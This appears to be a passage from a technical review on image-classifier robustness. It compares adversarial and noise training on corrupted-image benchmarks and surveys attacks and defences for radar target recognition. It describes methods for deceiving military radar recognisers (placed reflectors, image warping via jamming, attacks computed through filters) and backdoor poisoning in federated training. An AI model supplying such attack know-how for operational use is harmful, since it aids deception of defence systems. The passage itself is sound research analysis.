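Rusak and colleagues used ImageNet-C to test adversarially trained networks that other groups had released. For a 50-layer ResNet, average accuracy was 29.1% with adversarial training and 39.2% without it. For a 152-layer ResNet, the figures were 35.0% and 45.0%. The losses were severe for fog and contrast. Accuracy on the three noise corruptions, calculated from the reported averages with and without them, fell from about 27% to 17% for the smaller network but only from about 33% to 31% for the larger one, whose losses were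 mostly on other corruptions.

These networks were also worse at recognising clean photographs. In another test in the same paper, the adversarially trained 50-layer network classified 60.5% of clean images correctly, compared with 75.2% for the ordinary one. Dividing corrupted by clean accuracy, as Laugros and colleagues do, gives 0.48 for the adversarially trained network and 0.52 for the ordinary one. The ten-point loss in accuracy on corrupted images looks small by this measure, because a network that recognises fewer clean images will also recognise fewer corrupted ones, but it still matters to someone choosing a network to deploy.

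### Smaller attacks in training

Kireev and colleagues noticed that earlier studies had used released networks without adjusting the attack budget. Developers had chosen those budgets to resist attacks, and nobody had checked whether they also suited corruptions. Kireev and colleagues trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 at a range of ℓ∞ and ℓ2 budgets, with flips and crops as the only other augmentation, and tested them on the 15 main corruptions.

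The ordinary network averaged 74.6% accuracy on the corrupted images. Adversarial training at the usual ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 lowered this to 73.8%, but training at 1/255, a change of one grey level, raised it to 82.7%. The best ℓ2 budget was 0.1, a fifth of the widely used 0.5. It raised the average to 83.4%, while clean accuracy fell only from 95.1% to 93.6%. Accuracy on Gaussian noise showed one of the largest improvements, from 47.1% to 83.4% at this ℓ2 budget.

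The √d result from the previous section explains why training against changes of norm 0.1 helps with noise of norm 2 to 5. For a flat boundary at distance 0.1 from an image, the linear formula gives an error rate of 0.6% at the benchmark's lowest severity and 16% at its highest. Moving the boundary out to 0.2 would cut the error rate at the highest severity to about 2%. Training doesn't secure the full margin for every test image, but the calculation shows that a margin of this size can substantially reduce errors.

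Adversarial training doesn't improve accuracy under every corruption. Accuracy under fog was 88.5% without adversarial training, 77.5% at an ℓ2 budget of 0.1 and 54.1% at a budget of 1. Under reduced contrast it was 76.4%, 63.5% and 44.0%. Even the smallest budget tested, 0.01, lowered both. Accuracy under motion blur rose from 79.1% to 82.3%, then fell to 75.3% at the largest budget. One likely reason for the losses is that fog and low contrast shrink the differences between neighbouring parts of an image, and adversarial training makes a network less sensitive to small differences. For a camera or scanner whose gain drifts, the contrast result suggests that making a classifier more robust to noise can make it less robust to changes in gain.

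A corruption's size predicts these effects poorly. Fog and brightness changes have similar ℓ2 norms, up to 10.2 and 13.0 at the highest severity, but the network with the budget of 0.1 classified 92.0% of the brightened images correctly and 77.5% of the foggy ones.

The benefit nearly vanished on larger images when Kireev and colleagues repeated the experiment on ImageNet-100, which contains every tenth class of ImageNet. The ordinary network averaged 47.5% accuracy on corrupted images, compared with 47.7% for the best ℓ∞ network and 48.4% for the best ℓ2 network. Even with a tuned budget, adversarial training therefore helps clearly on small CIFAR-10 images but only slightly on ordinary photographs.

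Adversarial training can also limit the attack inside the network instead of using only a pixel norm. One version adds small worst-case changes to the outputs of several layers as well as to the image. Compared with pixel-norm training, it raised average accuracy on CIFAR-10-C from 83.4% to 84.1%, and accuracy under Gaussian noise from 83.4% to 86.0%. AugMix, which trains on mixtures of ordinary image edits instead of attacks, reached 88.6% on CIFAR-10-C in its stronger form, and 89.6% when combined with the layer attacks.

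Adversarial training also made the networks less overconfident. The expected calibration error, the average gap between a network's confidence and its accuracy, fell from 16.6% to 10.5% on the corrupted CIFAR-10 images at the best ℓ2 budget.

### Why the gain peaks

Sridhar, Dutta and colleagues (2022) give the most detailed figures by budget in *Towards Alternative Techniques for Improving Adversarial Robustness*. They trained ResNet18 at every whole-number ℓ∞ budget from 1/255 to 12/255 and tested each network on all 19 corruptions of CIFAR-10-C, including speckle. The table shows accuracy in percent for some of these budgets, with accuracy under a PGD attack of 8/255 in the last column.

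| Training budget (in 1/255) | Clean images | Gaussian noise | Speckle noise | Reduced contrast | PGD attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary training) | 85.6 | 51.3 | 61.7 | 57.7 | 0.0 |
| 1 | 92.3 | 80.6 | 83.8 | 59.2 | 7.7 |
| 3 | 90.2 | 84.6 | 85.6 | 51.2 | 29.3 |
| 8 | 83.6 | 79.3 | 79.9 | 42.5 | 48.8 |
| 12 | 76.5 | 73.2 | 73.6 | 39.2 | 52.5 |

Accuracy under both Gaussian noise and speckle peaks at a budget of 3, while accuracy under the attack is still rising at 12. A developer who chose the network most resistant to an 8/255 attack would therefore lose 11 to 12 points of accuracy under noise.

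Most of the peak arises because larger budgets make the network less sensitive to noise but also lower its clean accuracy. Between budgets of 1 and 3, the accuracy lost to Gaussian noise shrinks by 6 points, while clean accuracy falls by only 2. Between 3 and 12, the loss from noise shrinks by only 2.3 points, from 5.6 to 3.3, while clean accuracy falls by 13.7. Kireev and colleagues give the same explanation for the peak in their own results.

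Sridhar and colleagues propose a different cause. Their ResNet18 uses ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and pass positive inputs on unchanged. A disturbance that moves a unit's input across zero switches the unit on or off. They found that the average input to the last ReLU units was farther from zero in networks trained with small budgets, so a large corruption might switch fewer of them. This is a correlation across networks, and they did not test whether shifting the inputs changes robustness. The loss of clean accuracy explains the peak without this mechanism.

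Two problems limit what can be concluded from the table. The network without adversarial training is weak, with a clean accuracy of 85.6%, whereas Kireev and colleagues reached 95.1% with a similar one. Sridhar and colleagues also trained it for 50 passes through the data and the others for 200, so part of the jump between budgets 0 and 1 probably comes from better training. The weak baseline also changes how the standard budget of 8/255 compares with ordinary training. Its accuracy is 9 points higher on average here, but a point lower in the experiments of Kireev and colleagues. For Gaussian noise the two baselines are close, at 51.3% and 47.1%, so the large gain under noise doesn't depend on which one is used.

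The paper also contains two conflicting sets of clean accuracies. The network with budget 12 scores 83.5% in one and 76.5% in the other. The table above uses the second set, which fits better with the rest of the data. In the first set, the network with budget 1 scores lower on clean images (88.3%) than on images with altered brightness (90.6%).

Of these four papers, only Sridhar and colleagues report separate results for adversarially trained networks under speckle. Kireev and colleagues include speckle in an average over the four extra corruptions, which they used to check their choice of budget. Laugros and colleagues dropped speckle from their set of ten after finding that networks trained on one noise also resist the others. A network trained on Gaussian noise scored 0.98 on Gaussian, salt-and-pepper and speckle noise, and one trained on speckle scored between 0.96 and 0.99 on the three.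 Speckle also behaves almost exactly like Gaussian noise on the benchmark, as expected from the Gaussian shortcut. These results don't show how networks handle noise that has grain.

### Training on noise instead of attacks

Developers can also train on noise directly. Earlier attempts had shown little benefit beyond the noise used in training, which Rusak and colleagues traced to poor tuning. They took a 50-layer ResNet already trained on ImageNet and continued its training with Gaussian noise added to half of the images in each batch. Of the standard deviations they tried, about 0.5 worked best, which is half the range from black to white.

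This raised average accuracy on ImageNet-C from 39.2% to 49.4% and hardly changed clean accuracy (76.1% before, 75.9% after). Because Gaussian noise is one of the 15 corruptions, accuracy on the 12 that aren't noise is a fairer measure. It rose from 42.3% to 47.1%, so the training also helped with blur, weather and digital corruptions. Sampling the standard deviation from the benchmark's own five levels gave better results on the three noises but only 45.2% on the other 12 corruptions. Training on speckle instead gave 46.4% on all 15, ahead of nearly every earlier method.

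Kireev and colleagues found that when training with noise, it is essential to leave half of each batch clean. When they added noise to every training image, the network's loss was lowest near the training noise level and rose for both stronger and weaker noise. The norm of such noise hardly varies, so the network is never trained on smaller disturbances. Adversarial training uses the worst change of any size within the allowed norm, and networks trained this way did not show the problem.

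| Training | Average on CIFAR-10-C | Gaussian noise in CIFAR-10-C | Average on ImageNet-100-C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 74.6% | 47.1% | 47.5% |
| Attacks, best ℓ2 budget | 83.4% | 83.4% | 48.4% |
| Gaussian noise on every image | 80.5% | 87.8% | 46.7% |
| Gaussian noise on half the images | 85.0% | 90.8% | 55.2% |

The figures are from Kireev and colleagues. Noise training with half the images clean beats adversarial training in all three columns, most clearly on ImageNet-100. The comparison somewhat favours noise training because the test contains the same kind of noise, but a developer who knows a camera will produce noise has the same advantage.

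Noise training gave modest protection against very small attacks. Rusak and colleagues attacked their networks with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.001, about a quarter of a grey level. Accuracy under attack was 18.1% for the ordinary network, 28.1% for the noise-trained one and 58.5% for an adversarially trained one. Results from Laugros and colleagues suggest that the protection from noise training disappears at the larger budgets in common use.

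To find the most harmful noise, Rusak and colleagues also trained a second network, the generator, to turn Gaussian noise into the noise that most disrupts the classifier. The generator processes each pixel separately, so it can't produce patterns across the image, and it doesn't take the image as input. Its noise falls between the average case and the worst case, because the distribution is adversarial but each sample is random.

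They compared types of noise by increasing the strength of each until the classifier made a mistake. For the ordinary network, the median ℓ2 norm at the first mistake was 39.0 for Gaussian noise, 39.1 for uniform noise and 16.2 for the generator's noise. The first two figures agree with the linear model of the previous section, in which only the covariance of the noise matters. The third fits less easily, because the generator's noise also has no pattern between pixels, yet it caused a mistake at less than half the norm. The generator can still link the red, green and blue values of a pixel, which changes the covariance and may explain part of the effect. The rest would have to come from the shape of the distribution. A network's accuracy under Gaussian noise is therefore not a safe lower limit for its accuracy under other independent noise of the same strength, and single-look speckle, which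 has a long tail, needs to be tested separately.

Training the classifier against a constantly updated generator made it far more robust. The median noise norm at the first mistake rose to 136.7 for Gaussian noise and 95.4 for noise from newly trained generators, compared with 74.8 and 31.8 after ordinary noise training. Accuracy on ImageNet-C rose to 51.1%. A version whose noise could be correlated within patches of three by three pixels reached 50.4% but did better on snow, which the learned patterns resembled. This correlated noise is the only training noise in these four papers with a grain at all like that of speckle, though the grain is still small.

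### Transfer between kinds of attack

Robustness to one attack does not guarantee robustness to another, but it carries over well between methods that search the same set of changes. Laugros and colleagues trained each of their networks with one gradient attack and tested it with four, all of which limit the change to each pixel. Under PGD, the ordinary network scored 0.00, a network trained on the one-step gradient attack scored 0.27, and one trained on PGD itself scored 0.42.

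Robustness transfers less reliably between different sets of image changes. Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *Transfer of Adversarial Robustness between Perturbation Types*, trained networks against ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ attacks, elastic distortions and JPEG artefacts on 100 ImageNet classes. According to Kireev and colleagues, training on norm-bounded attacks could help against the distortions and artefacts, but sometimes the robustness did not transfer, and sometimes the training did harm. Rusak and colleagues saw this as contradicting their own results, because their adversarially trained network did slightly worse on the elastic and JPEG corruptions of ImageNet-C. But Kang and colleagues optimised their distortions to fool the network, while those in ImageNet-C are not aimed at any network, so a defence can help against the first kind without changing performance on the second.

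Florian Tramèr and Dan Boneh proved in 2019 that some kinds of robustness conflict. According to Rusak and colleagues, the proof shows that, for a simple classification task, robustness to ℓ∞ attacks does not transfer to ℓ1 attacks or to rotations and translations, or vice versa. Tramèr and Boneh supported the proof with experiments on MNIST and CIFAR-10.

An invented example shows how such a conflict can arise. Each input belongs to one of two equally common classes and has one strong feature, equal to +1 in the first class and −1 in the second. It also has 10,000 weak features, each equal to +0.02 in the first class and −0.02 in the second, plus independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation 1. The strong feature alone always identifies the class. The sum of the weak features has a mean of ±200 and a standard deviation of 100, so its sign identifies the class 97.7% of the time.

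An ℓ∞ attacker with a budget of 0.04 can shift every weak feature by 0.04, which makes the weak features look exactly like those of the other class but barely changes the strong feature. An ℓ1 attacker with a budget of 2 can change the strong feature from +1 to −1, but can change the sum of the weak features by only 2.

| Classifier uses | No attack | ℓ∞ attack (0.04) | ℓ1 attack (2) |
|---|---|---|---|
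| The strong feature | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| The sum of the weak features | 97.7% | 2.3% | 97.6% |

No classifier can achieve accuracies under the two attacks that add up to more than 100%. After the ℓ∞ attack, an input from the first class has a strong feature of +1 and weak features centred on −0.02. An input from the second class has exactly the same distribution after the ℓ1 attack, so any label that is right for one is wrong for the other. The same is true with the classes exchanged.

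The conflict depends on both attackers choosing their changes. Random changes to the weak features would mostly cancel out, so the example gives no reason to expect robustness to small attacks to conflict with robustness to noise. In the CIFAR-10 results, the two improve together at small budgets.

### Network design and training data

The design of a network affects its accuracy under noise, but the effect depends heavily on training. Sridhar and colleagues repeated their tests on WideResNet-28-10, which is deeper than ResNet18 and has far more channels per layer. After ordinary training, the two networks had nearly the same clean accuracy (85.5% and 85.6%), but the wide network was much less accurate under Gaussian noise (28.4%, compared with 51.3% for ResNet18) and speckle (40.7%, compared with 61.7%). After adversarial training at a budget of 2/255, the wide network was about one percentage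 point more accurate than ResNet18 under both types of noise. Developers have to measure noise robustness separately, because clean accuracy did not reveal the large gap after ordinary training.

Kireev and colleagues compared the same wide design with their ResNet-18 and found much smaller differences. After ordinary training, the wide network averaged 75.6% accuracy on CIFAR-10-C and the small one 74.6%. After ℓ2 adversarial training, they averaged 85.5% and 83.4%. On ImageNet-C, Rusak and colleagues measured average accuracies of 21.1% for AlexNet, 39.2% for the 50-layer ResNet and 45.0% for the 152-layer one. Newer and deeper networks also classify more clean images correctly, so these averages don't separate robustness from general ability.

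The amount and kind of training data also matter. Rusak and colleagues cite work in which much larger training sets improved accuracy on corrupted images, and Kireev and colleagues cite similar gains from training on a very large collection of captioned images. Their own adversarial training experiments, like those of the other two groups, use convolutional networks and comparatively small datasets. They give no figures for vision transformers, which divide an image into patches and relate every patch to every other, so the best budgets found here may not suit those models.

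## Radar target recognition under speckle and under attack

Radar images contain speckle from the start, unlike the photographs in the tests above, which were clean until someone added noise. Networks that identify objects in radar images therefore have to work despite speckle. The best-studied task is automatic target recognition, in which a classifier names the type of vehicle or ship in a small SAR image. Many of the applications are military, so an opponent has a reason to deceive the classifier. Researchers have tested these networks with added speckle and with attacks, but rarely under conditions that allow a direct comparison.

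### The MSTAR vehicles

Most of this research uses MSTAR (Moving and Stationary Target Acquisition and Recognition), a collection of radar images released by two US military research agencies in the 1990s. It shows ten types of ground vehicle, including tanks, personnel carriers, a truck and a bulldozer. According to *Scattering Model Guided Adversarial Examples for SAR Target Recognition* (Peng, Peng and colleagues, 2022), an airborne radar with a resolution of one foot imaged each vehicle from all sides, about one degree apart. Each image has 128 by 128 pixels. The standard split has 2,747 training images, taken with the radar looking down at 17 degrees, and 2,425 test images taken at 15 degrees.

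This test is easy because each class is represented by a single vehicle, which appears in both training and test images at nearly the same viewing angles. The eight networks that Peng and colleagues trained classified 96.3% to 98.1% of the test images correctly, and specialised networks exceed 99%.

If all the images of one vehicle come from the same patch of ground, a network can also learn the brightness and texture of that ground instead of the vehicle. *SRAW-Attack* (Zhang, Qin and colleagues, 2026) cites two earlier studies which found that background clutter in SAR images influences networks' predictions, and that biases in the data encourage networks to overfit to that clutter. High accuracy on MSTAR is therefore weak evidence that a network would recognise the same vehicle on different ground.

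Speckle grains in MSTAR images are also larger than one pixel. Peng and colleagues reproduce the image formation by padding 85 by 85 radar measurements with zeros to obtain 128 by 128 pixels. The 16,384 pixels therefore contain at most 7,225 independent complex values, and the window function that suppresses false echoes around bright points blurs the image further. Noise drawn separately for each pixel thus has a finer grain than MSTAR speckle.

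### Tests with added speckle

Two papers from 2026 propose recognisers meant to withstand speckle, but neither reports a basic result, accuracy at increasing levels of noise.

In *FSCE*, Lin, Cheng and colleagues (2026) add a filtering stage near the input of an 18-layer ResNet. The stage splits the network's early features into two halves. One half passes through convolutions of several sizes, which preserve shapes, and the other through a wavelet transform, which separates coarse structure from fine detail. During training, a larger network also guides the smaller one with its predicted class probabilities.

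Lin and colleagues cite higher accuracy on ordinary test images as evidence that the network resists noise, but they do not test it at different levels of speckle. On MSTAR, the network reached 99.59% accuracy, compared with 99.13% for A-ConvNet, an older network designed for SAR. On 2,425 images, that is about 10 errors instead of 21.

The gains on ships look larger. Accuracy rose from 83.01% for the plain ResNet to 89.32% for the full method on images from the Gaofen-3 satellite, and from 72.17% to 76.42% on images from Sentinel-1. But the test sets are small, and the Gaofen-3 gain amounts to about 13 images. That gain also depends on the temperature, a training parameter that controls how much the larger network's probabilities are evened out. The 89.32% was reached at the chosen temperature of 3. At 5, accuracy was only 84.47%, the same as without the larger network's guidance. Lin and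 colleagues describe a training set and a test set but no third set for choosing such values. If they chose the temperature on the test images, the reported gain is too optimistic.

*Noise-Aware and Dynamically Adaptive Federated Defense Framework for SAR Image Target Recognition* (Hou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) does vary the speckle, but its main subject is federated learning, in which several sites train copies of a model on their own images and send only the model updates to a central server, which combines them. A malicious site can plant a backdoor by adding a small bright pattern to some of its training images and giving them a false label. The combined model then works normally until the pattern appears. With the data divided evenly among ten sites and poisoning in every round, the backdoor succeeded on 96.5% of images when the server simply averaged the updates and on 7.5% with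 the defence.

Part of that defence is training on images with simulated speckle. Hou and colleagues write the noisy image as x(1 + N), plus a copy of the suspected trigger, where N follows a gamma distribution with three looks. In the usual speckle model, the gamma variable itself multiplies the image. Because a gamma variable is never negative, the factor 1 + N can only brighten a pixel, whereas three-look speckle in the usual model darkens 58% of pixels. If N has mean 1, the average brightness doubles and the noise-to-signal ratio is 0.29, the same as for twelve-look speckle. The software may subtract the mean, but the formula does not include that step.

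Removing this training step raised the backdoor's success rate from 7.5% to 13.0% and lowered accuracy on clean MSTAR images from 95.1% to 94.1%. Because the step combines speckle with trigger patterns, the comparison does not show how much the speckle contributed.

In a separate test, they added gamma speckle at 8, 4, 2 and 1 looks to test images from MSTAR and from a collection of ships. They report that the other methods lost accuracy as the speckle grew and that their own had the highest overall score on both datasets, measured as the area under the curve of accuracy against looks. If the horizontal axis is the number of looks itself, accuracy at eight looks makes up 29% of the score, accuracy at four looks 43%, and accuracy at one look only 7%. The score could therefore stay high even if accuracy collapsed under the strongest speckle. For example, a model with 90% accuracy at eight,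 four and two looks and 20% at one would score 85%, the same as a model with 85% at every level.

The added speckle also combines with the speckle already in MSTAR images. MSTAR stores one complex number per pixel, which corresponds to a single look. The table gives the resulting noise-to-signal ratios on uniform ground, calculated from the multiplicative model. The ratios depend on whether the pixels hold intensity or amplitude.

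| Looks of the added speckle | On a clean scene | On single-look intensity | On single-look amplitude |
|---|---|---|---|
| None added | 0 | 1.00 | 0.52 |
| 8 | 0.35 | 1.12 | 0.66 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 1.22 | 0.77 |
| 2 | 0.71 | 1.41 | 0.95 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.73 | 1.24 |

Going from eight looks to one nearly triples the noise when simulated speckle is applied to a clean scene, but raises it by only about half when applied to intensity images that already contain speckle. Even the mildest setting makes those images noisier than any real single-look image, so a recogniser's accuracy in such a test doesn't predict its accuracy on a radar that averages eight looks. To predict that, a tester would need measured images processed at different numbers of looks.

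### From simulated to measured images

Measured images of military vehicles are scarce, so developers also train recognisers on simulated ones. Lin and colleagues cite the mismatch between simulated and measured images as one reason researchers adapt models from one kind to the other. Part of the mismatch is in the speckle. A simulator may leave it out, generate it with the wrong grain, or spread it evenly over a vehicle whose echo comes from a few metal corners.

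Adding Gaussian noise during training can close some of this gap if the images are first converted to a logarithmic scale. With the logarithmic mapping that Kim and colleagues use for SAR amplitudes, single-look speckle has a standard deviation of about 0.09 on a scale from 0 to 1, or 24 grey levels, over most of the brightness range. Gaussian noise of that size therefore matches the strength of the speckle in both bright and dark areas. On a linear scale, no single standard deviation would work, because speckle is stronger on a bright vehicle than on dark ground.

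This matches the strength of the speckle but not its skewed distribution or spatial correlation. A network trained this way can learn not to depend on exact pixel values, but its training doesn't include the false spots and edges that correlated speckle produces.

### What an attacker is allowed to change

Early attacks on SAR recognisers came directly from work on photographs and limited the change to each pixel. They can be extremely effective. In *Semantic Smoothing via Novel View Synthesis for Robust SAR Image Classification*, Brignac, Tian and colleagues (2026) tested an MSTAR classifier with 90.0% accuracy on clean images. PGD lowered its accuracy to 44.0% with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.001, to 7.1% with 0.002, and to zero with 0.005. If the images hold values from 0 to 1, these budgets range from a quarter of a grey level to little more than one, while speckle routinely changes a bright pixel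 by dozens.

Zhang and colleagues found PGD much less effective: across eight networks, it changed the label of 73% of the images that the network had classified correctly. Yet their PGD images differ from the originals by about seven grey levels on average (calculated from the reported PSNR of 31.5 decibels), more than five times the budget that reduced the other classifier's accuracy to zero. Differences in preprocessing and training may explain some of this. The attack may also have been weak. Zhang and colleagues report neither its budget nor its number of steps, and one-step gradient attacks did almost as well, at 70%. Success rates from different SAR papers therefore can't be compared directly.

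The speckle-variant attack, also by Peng and colleagues, changes the speckle pattern while it constructs the perturbation, to try to fool networks the attacker can't inspect as well. Despite its name, it still limits the perturbation by a norm rather than by a statistical model of speckle. In their later paper, Peng and colleagues count it among the ℓp-norm attacks, which alter individual pixels and have little to do with how a radar forms an image.

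#### Adding reflectors

An opponent could attach radar-reflecting metal objects to the vehicle, but rarely has access to the pixels inside someone else's radar. Peng and colleagues simulate these objects with a standard physical model that describes each reflector, or scatterer, by seven numbers: its strength, two position coordinates, length, orientation, and how its echo varies with frequency and with viewing angle. From these numbers they compute how the reflector would appear in the image, including the spread of energy around it.

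The attack searches for the reflector that most increases the classifier's loss. It starts from 100 random candidates on the vehicle or in its shadow and improves them over at most 90 steps. Gradients guide the search, but the size of each step is partly random, and the attack sometimes accepts a worse candidate so that it doesn't get stuck at a local optimum. The attack limits the number and properties of the reflectors, and none may be brighter than the brightest point of the target.

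Peng and colleagues ran the attack on 1,000 test images that all eight networks had classified correctly. One reflector caused errors on 53.7% of the images on average, two on 77.1% and three on 87.2%. The rates for a single reflector ranged from 39.5% for MobileNetV2 to 67.3% for AlexNet. The attacker chooses at most seven numbers per reflector, compared with 7,744 pixel values in the 88 by 88 crop that A-ConvNet receives. The attack changes few pixels, but it can change them by almost the full brightness range, which makes the perturbation very large in the ℓ∞ norm.

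The attack can also cause errors in networks it was not designed for. Peng and colleagues designed sets of three reflectors against VGG11, and these sets caused errors on an average of 33.0% of images across the other seven networks.

A reflector in the vehicle's shadow would not work in practice, because little of the radar signal reaches it. Ye, Kannan and colleagues (2023), in *Realistic Scatterer Based Adversarial Attacks on SAR Image Classifiers*, therefore require every reflector to be on the vehicle itself, where it would also move with the vehicle. They add a term to the attack's objective that moves a reflector back whenever it drifts off the target. When Brignac and colleagues ran this attack on their classifier, accuracy fell from 90.0% to 59.2% with one reflector, 33.5% with two and 30.5% with three. They also ran the attack by Peng and colleagues, which allows reflectors in the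 shadow as well, and accuracy fell only slightly further, to 53.9%, 31.5% and 27.7%.

Ye and colleagues only simulated the reflectors. They also used fixed viewing directions, and a real reflector would look different from another angle.

#### Warping the image

In January 2026, Zhang and colleagues published an attack that moves parts of the image instead of adding anything to it. They divide the image into a three-by-three grid and place a control point at the centre of each cell. The attack shifts these points, and a smooth interpolation (a thin-plate spline) moves the rest of the image with them. The attacker chooses only 18 numbers, a horizontal and a vertical shift for each point. The attack uses gradients to find shifts that raise the loss, and after each step it brings any excessive shift back within its limit. The limit is tight for the central point, where the vehicle is, and looser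 for the eight points around it.

The warping attack succeeded on an average of 78.6% of correctly classified images across the eight networks, compared with 73.0% for PGD. The margin was largest for ConvNeXt, a convolutional network, at 10.3 points, followed by two transformers, ViT at 8.4 and Swin-T at 6.2. The PGD baseline may be weak, so these figures are better evidence that warping works than that it beats pixel attacks.

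The warped images differ from the originals by about eight grey levels on average, slightly more than the PGD images do. On two other measures, one comparing local structure and the other comparing the features of a trained network, the warped images are closer to the originals than the PGD images are. Moving speckle by a fraction of a grain can change a pixel's value considerably while the ground looks the same.

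Zhang and colleagues warp the finished image and say the attack remains difficult to carry out physically. They suggest it might be possible with deceptive jamming, in which a transmitter sends false echoes to the radar.

| Attack | What is limited | Numbers the attacker chooses | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, budget 0.001 | change to each pixel | one per pixel | accuracy falls from 90.0% to 44.0% (Brignac and colleagues) |
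| PGD, budget not stated | change to each pixel | one per pixel | 73.0% of correct labels change (Zhang and colleagues) |
| Three reflectors on target or shadow | number, strength and size of reflectors | up to 21 | 87.2% of correct labels change (Peng and colleagues) |
| Three reflectors on target only | the same, and their position | up to 21 | accuracy falls from 90.0% to 30.5% (Brignac and colleagues) |
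| Warping | shifts of nine control points | 18 | 78.6% of correct labels change (Zhang and colleagues) |

### Robustness that comes from the background

Zhang and colleagues loosened the limit on the background because they believe recognisers depend on it too much. They use the term "negative robustness" for a network that appears robust because it classifies the vehicle by the surrounding ground, which stays the same when the vehicle's appearance changes. Such a network would pass a test that disturbs only the vehicle but fail if the vehicle moved to another field.

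The idea is plausible for MSTAR, but their evidence for it is thin. They use Grad-CAM, which colours the parts of an image according to their influence on the prediction, and show examples in which the background matters more than the vehicle. Lin and colleagues used the same method on SAR images and found that a 101-layer ResNet focused on the target. Heat maps can support either view, depending on the network and the images selected.

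The success of the warping attack doesn't settle the matter either. A gentle warp hardly changes the average brightness or texture of the ground, so a network that relied on those properties should be almost unaffected. The attack might succeed because it distorts the outline of the vehicle's shadow, or because the network has memorised details of the speckle. Zhang and colleagues also split MSTAR at random into training and test images, three to one. Because the images are one degree apart, most test images have a near neighbour in the training set showing the same vehicle on the same ground. Memorising the background therefore helps more on the test images than it would under the standard split.

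The reflector attacks are evidence that the classifier does not rely entirely on the background. Three reflectors placed only on the vehicle made Brignac and colleagues' classifier mislabel more than two thirds of the images, even though most of the ground was unchanged. A direct test would paste each vehicle onto the ground from another class's images and count how often the classifier predicts the class that the ground came from.

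Reliance on the background would also distort speckle tests. Added speckle changes the texture of the ground, so a network that uses this texture as a clue could lose accuracy even if it could still make out the vehicle. The loss would then be a poor measure of how speckle affects vehicle recognition.

### Training on one attack and testing on another

Zhang and colleagues trained a ResNet on PGD attacks and then attacked it with PGD, warping and seven other methods. They also tested randomized smoothing and JPEG compression as defences. The table gives the percentage of correctly classified images on which each attack succeeded.

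| Attack | No defence | Training on PGD | Randomized smoothing | JPEG compression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-step gradient attack | 64.5 | 45.7 | 64.0 | 61.4 |
| PGD | 79.1 | 48.3 | 77.0 | 46.2 |
| DeCoWa (pixel changes, using warped copies) | 76.5 | 43.6 | 77.0 | 73.9 |
| Warping | 81.7 | 63.0 | 79.7 | 78.6 |

Training on PGD examples reduced PGD's success rate by 31 points and the warping attack's by 19. Some robustness therefore transferred from pixel changes to deformations, though the warping attack still succeeded on nearly two thirds of the images. DeCoWa also uses warps, but only to find pixel changes that work on many versions of an image. The training reduced its success rate by 33 points, about as much as for PGD. The benefit of the training seems to depend more on what an attack changes in the image than on how it searches.

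JPEG compression removed much of the PGD perturbation and almost none of the warping because it discards fine detail. Randomized smoothing had little effect on either, and DeCoWa was slightly more successful against smoothing. This may be because the noise was too weak, or because the network was not trained on noisy images. Zhang and colleagues do not report the noise level.

Peng and colleagues found that training on pixel attacks was almost ineffective against reflectors, while training A-ConvNet on the reflector attack itself raised accuracy under that attack by more than 40 points on average. The difference from the warping result makes sense because a network trained against small changes spread over the whole image has never been trained on a new bright spot as strong as the vehicle's own echoes. This evidence suggests that pixel-norm training is close to useless against physical attacks,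 even if it produces good scores under PGD.

### Filters and despeckling networks

Removing speckle before classification might also remove an attack, since both add fluctuations that don't belong to the scene. Peng and colleagues point out that noise, filtering and denoising can all disrupt small pixel perturbations. They report that their adversarial reflectors withstand random noise, Gaussian filters and median filters better than pixel attacks do. A filter that erased these reflectors would also have to erase the real ones that a recogniser uses to identify the vehicle. Hou and colleagues warn that aggressive despeckling damages edges and other details needed for recognition.

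These tests involve an attacker who ignores the filter. An attacker who knows about it can account for it when computing the perturbation. For example, if the filter replaces each pixel with the average of its three-by-three neighbourhood, independent speckle falls to a third of its strength, and a perturbation that alternates between +ε and −ε in a chessboard pattern falls to a ninth. But a perturbation that keeps the same sign over patches much wider than three pixels passes through almost unchanged. The filter restricts the attacker to smooth patterns, which may still be enough to deceive the classifier.

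Because a despeckling network is differentiable, an attacker can also compute the gradient through it and the classifier together and run PGD on the pair. An averaging filter can never enlarge the largest pixel change in an image, but ordinary training does not guarantee this for a despeckling network, which learns to remove random speckle rather than to limit its response to chosen patterns. The network could therefore turn a faint perturbation into a visible false structure, or erase a real reflector. Good despeckling scores measure average performance and do not limit the damage an attacker can cause.

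### Smoothing over noise and over viewing angles

Brignac and colleagues place a more elaborate network in front of the classifier. Their method, semantic smoothing, replaces the noisy copies used in randomized smoothing with synthetic images of the same vehicle from other directions. A network first converts the input into a three-dimensional grid of features and projects this grid from a new viewing angle. A diffusion model (a generator that turns random noise into an image step by step) then generates the radar image for that angle. The classifier labels each new view, and the method outputs the most frequent label. They hope an attack designed for one image will not carry over to the synthetic views.

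A May 2026 comparison of the two kinds of smoothing used the same number of samples for each, with σ = 0.002 for the Gaussian noise. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Attack | Gaussian noise, 1 sample | Gaussian noise, 10 samples | New views, 1 sample | New views, 10 samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-step gradient attack, 0.001 | 63.45 | 62.91 | 84.72 | 94.72 |
| One-step gradient attack, 0.005 | 0.54 | 0.55 | 83.45 | 94.36 |
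| PGD, 0.001 | 45.09 | 45.09 | 82.90 | 95.45 |
| PGD, 0.005 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 82.36 | 94.18 |

The advantage of the synthetic views is very large, but Gaussian smoothing was unlikely to do well in this comparison. Noise with σ = 0.002 is half a grey level, too weak to counter an attack of similar size. With more noise, the classifier failed even on clean images, with accuracy of 28.9% at σ = 0.01 (about three grey levels) and 20.0% at σ = 0.02. A classifier this sensitive to noise is a poor basis for smoothing. Developers usually train the classifier on the same noise they will add later, but Brignac and colleagues describe no such training.

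Some of the figures are also hard to reconcile. On clean images, the undefended classifier scored 90.00% and smoothing with σ = 0.002 scored 99.45%. That is an implausibly large benefit from half a grey level of noise. The stated test set has 500 images, so every accuracy should be a multiple of 0.2%, and 99.45% is not. The columns may therefore come from different sets of images. Under PGD at 0.001, Gaussian smoothing stayed at 45.09% with one, five and ten samples but rose to 59.63% with 100. None of these irregularities is large enough to explain the 94-point gap under the stronger PGD attack.

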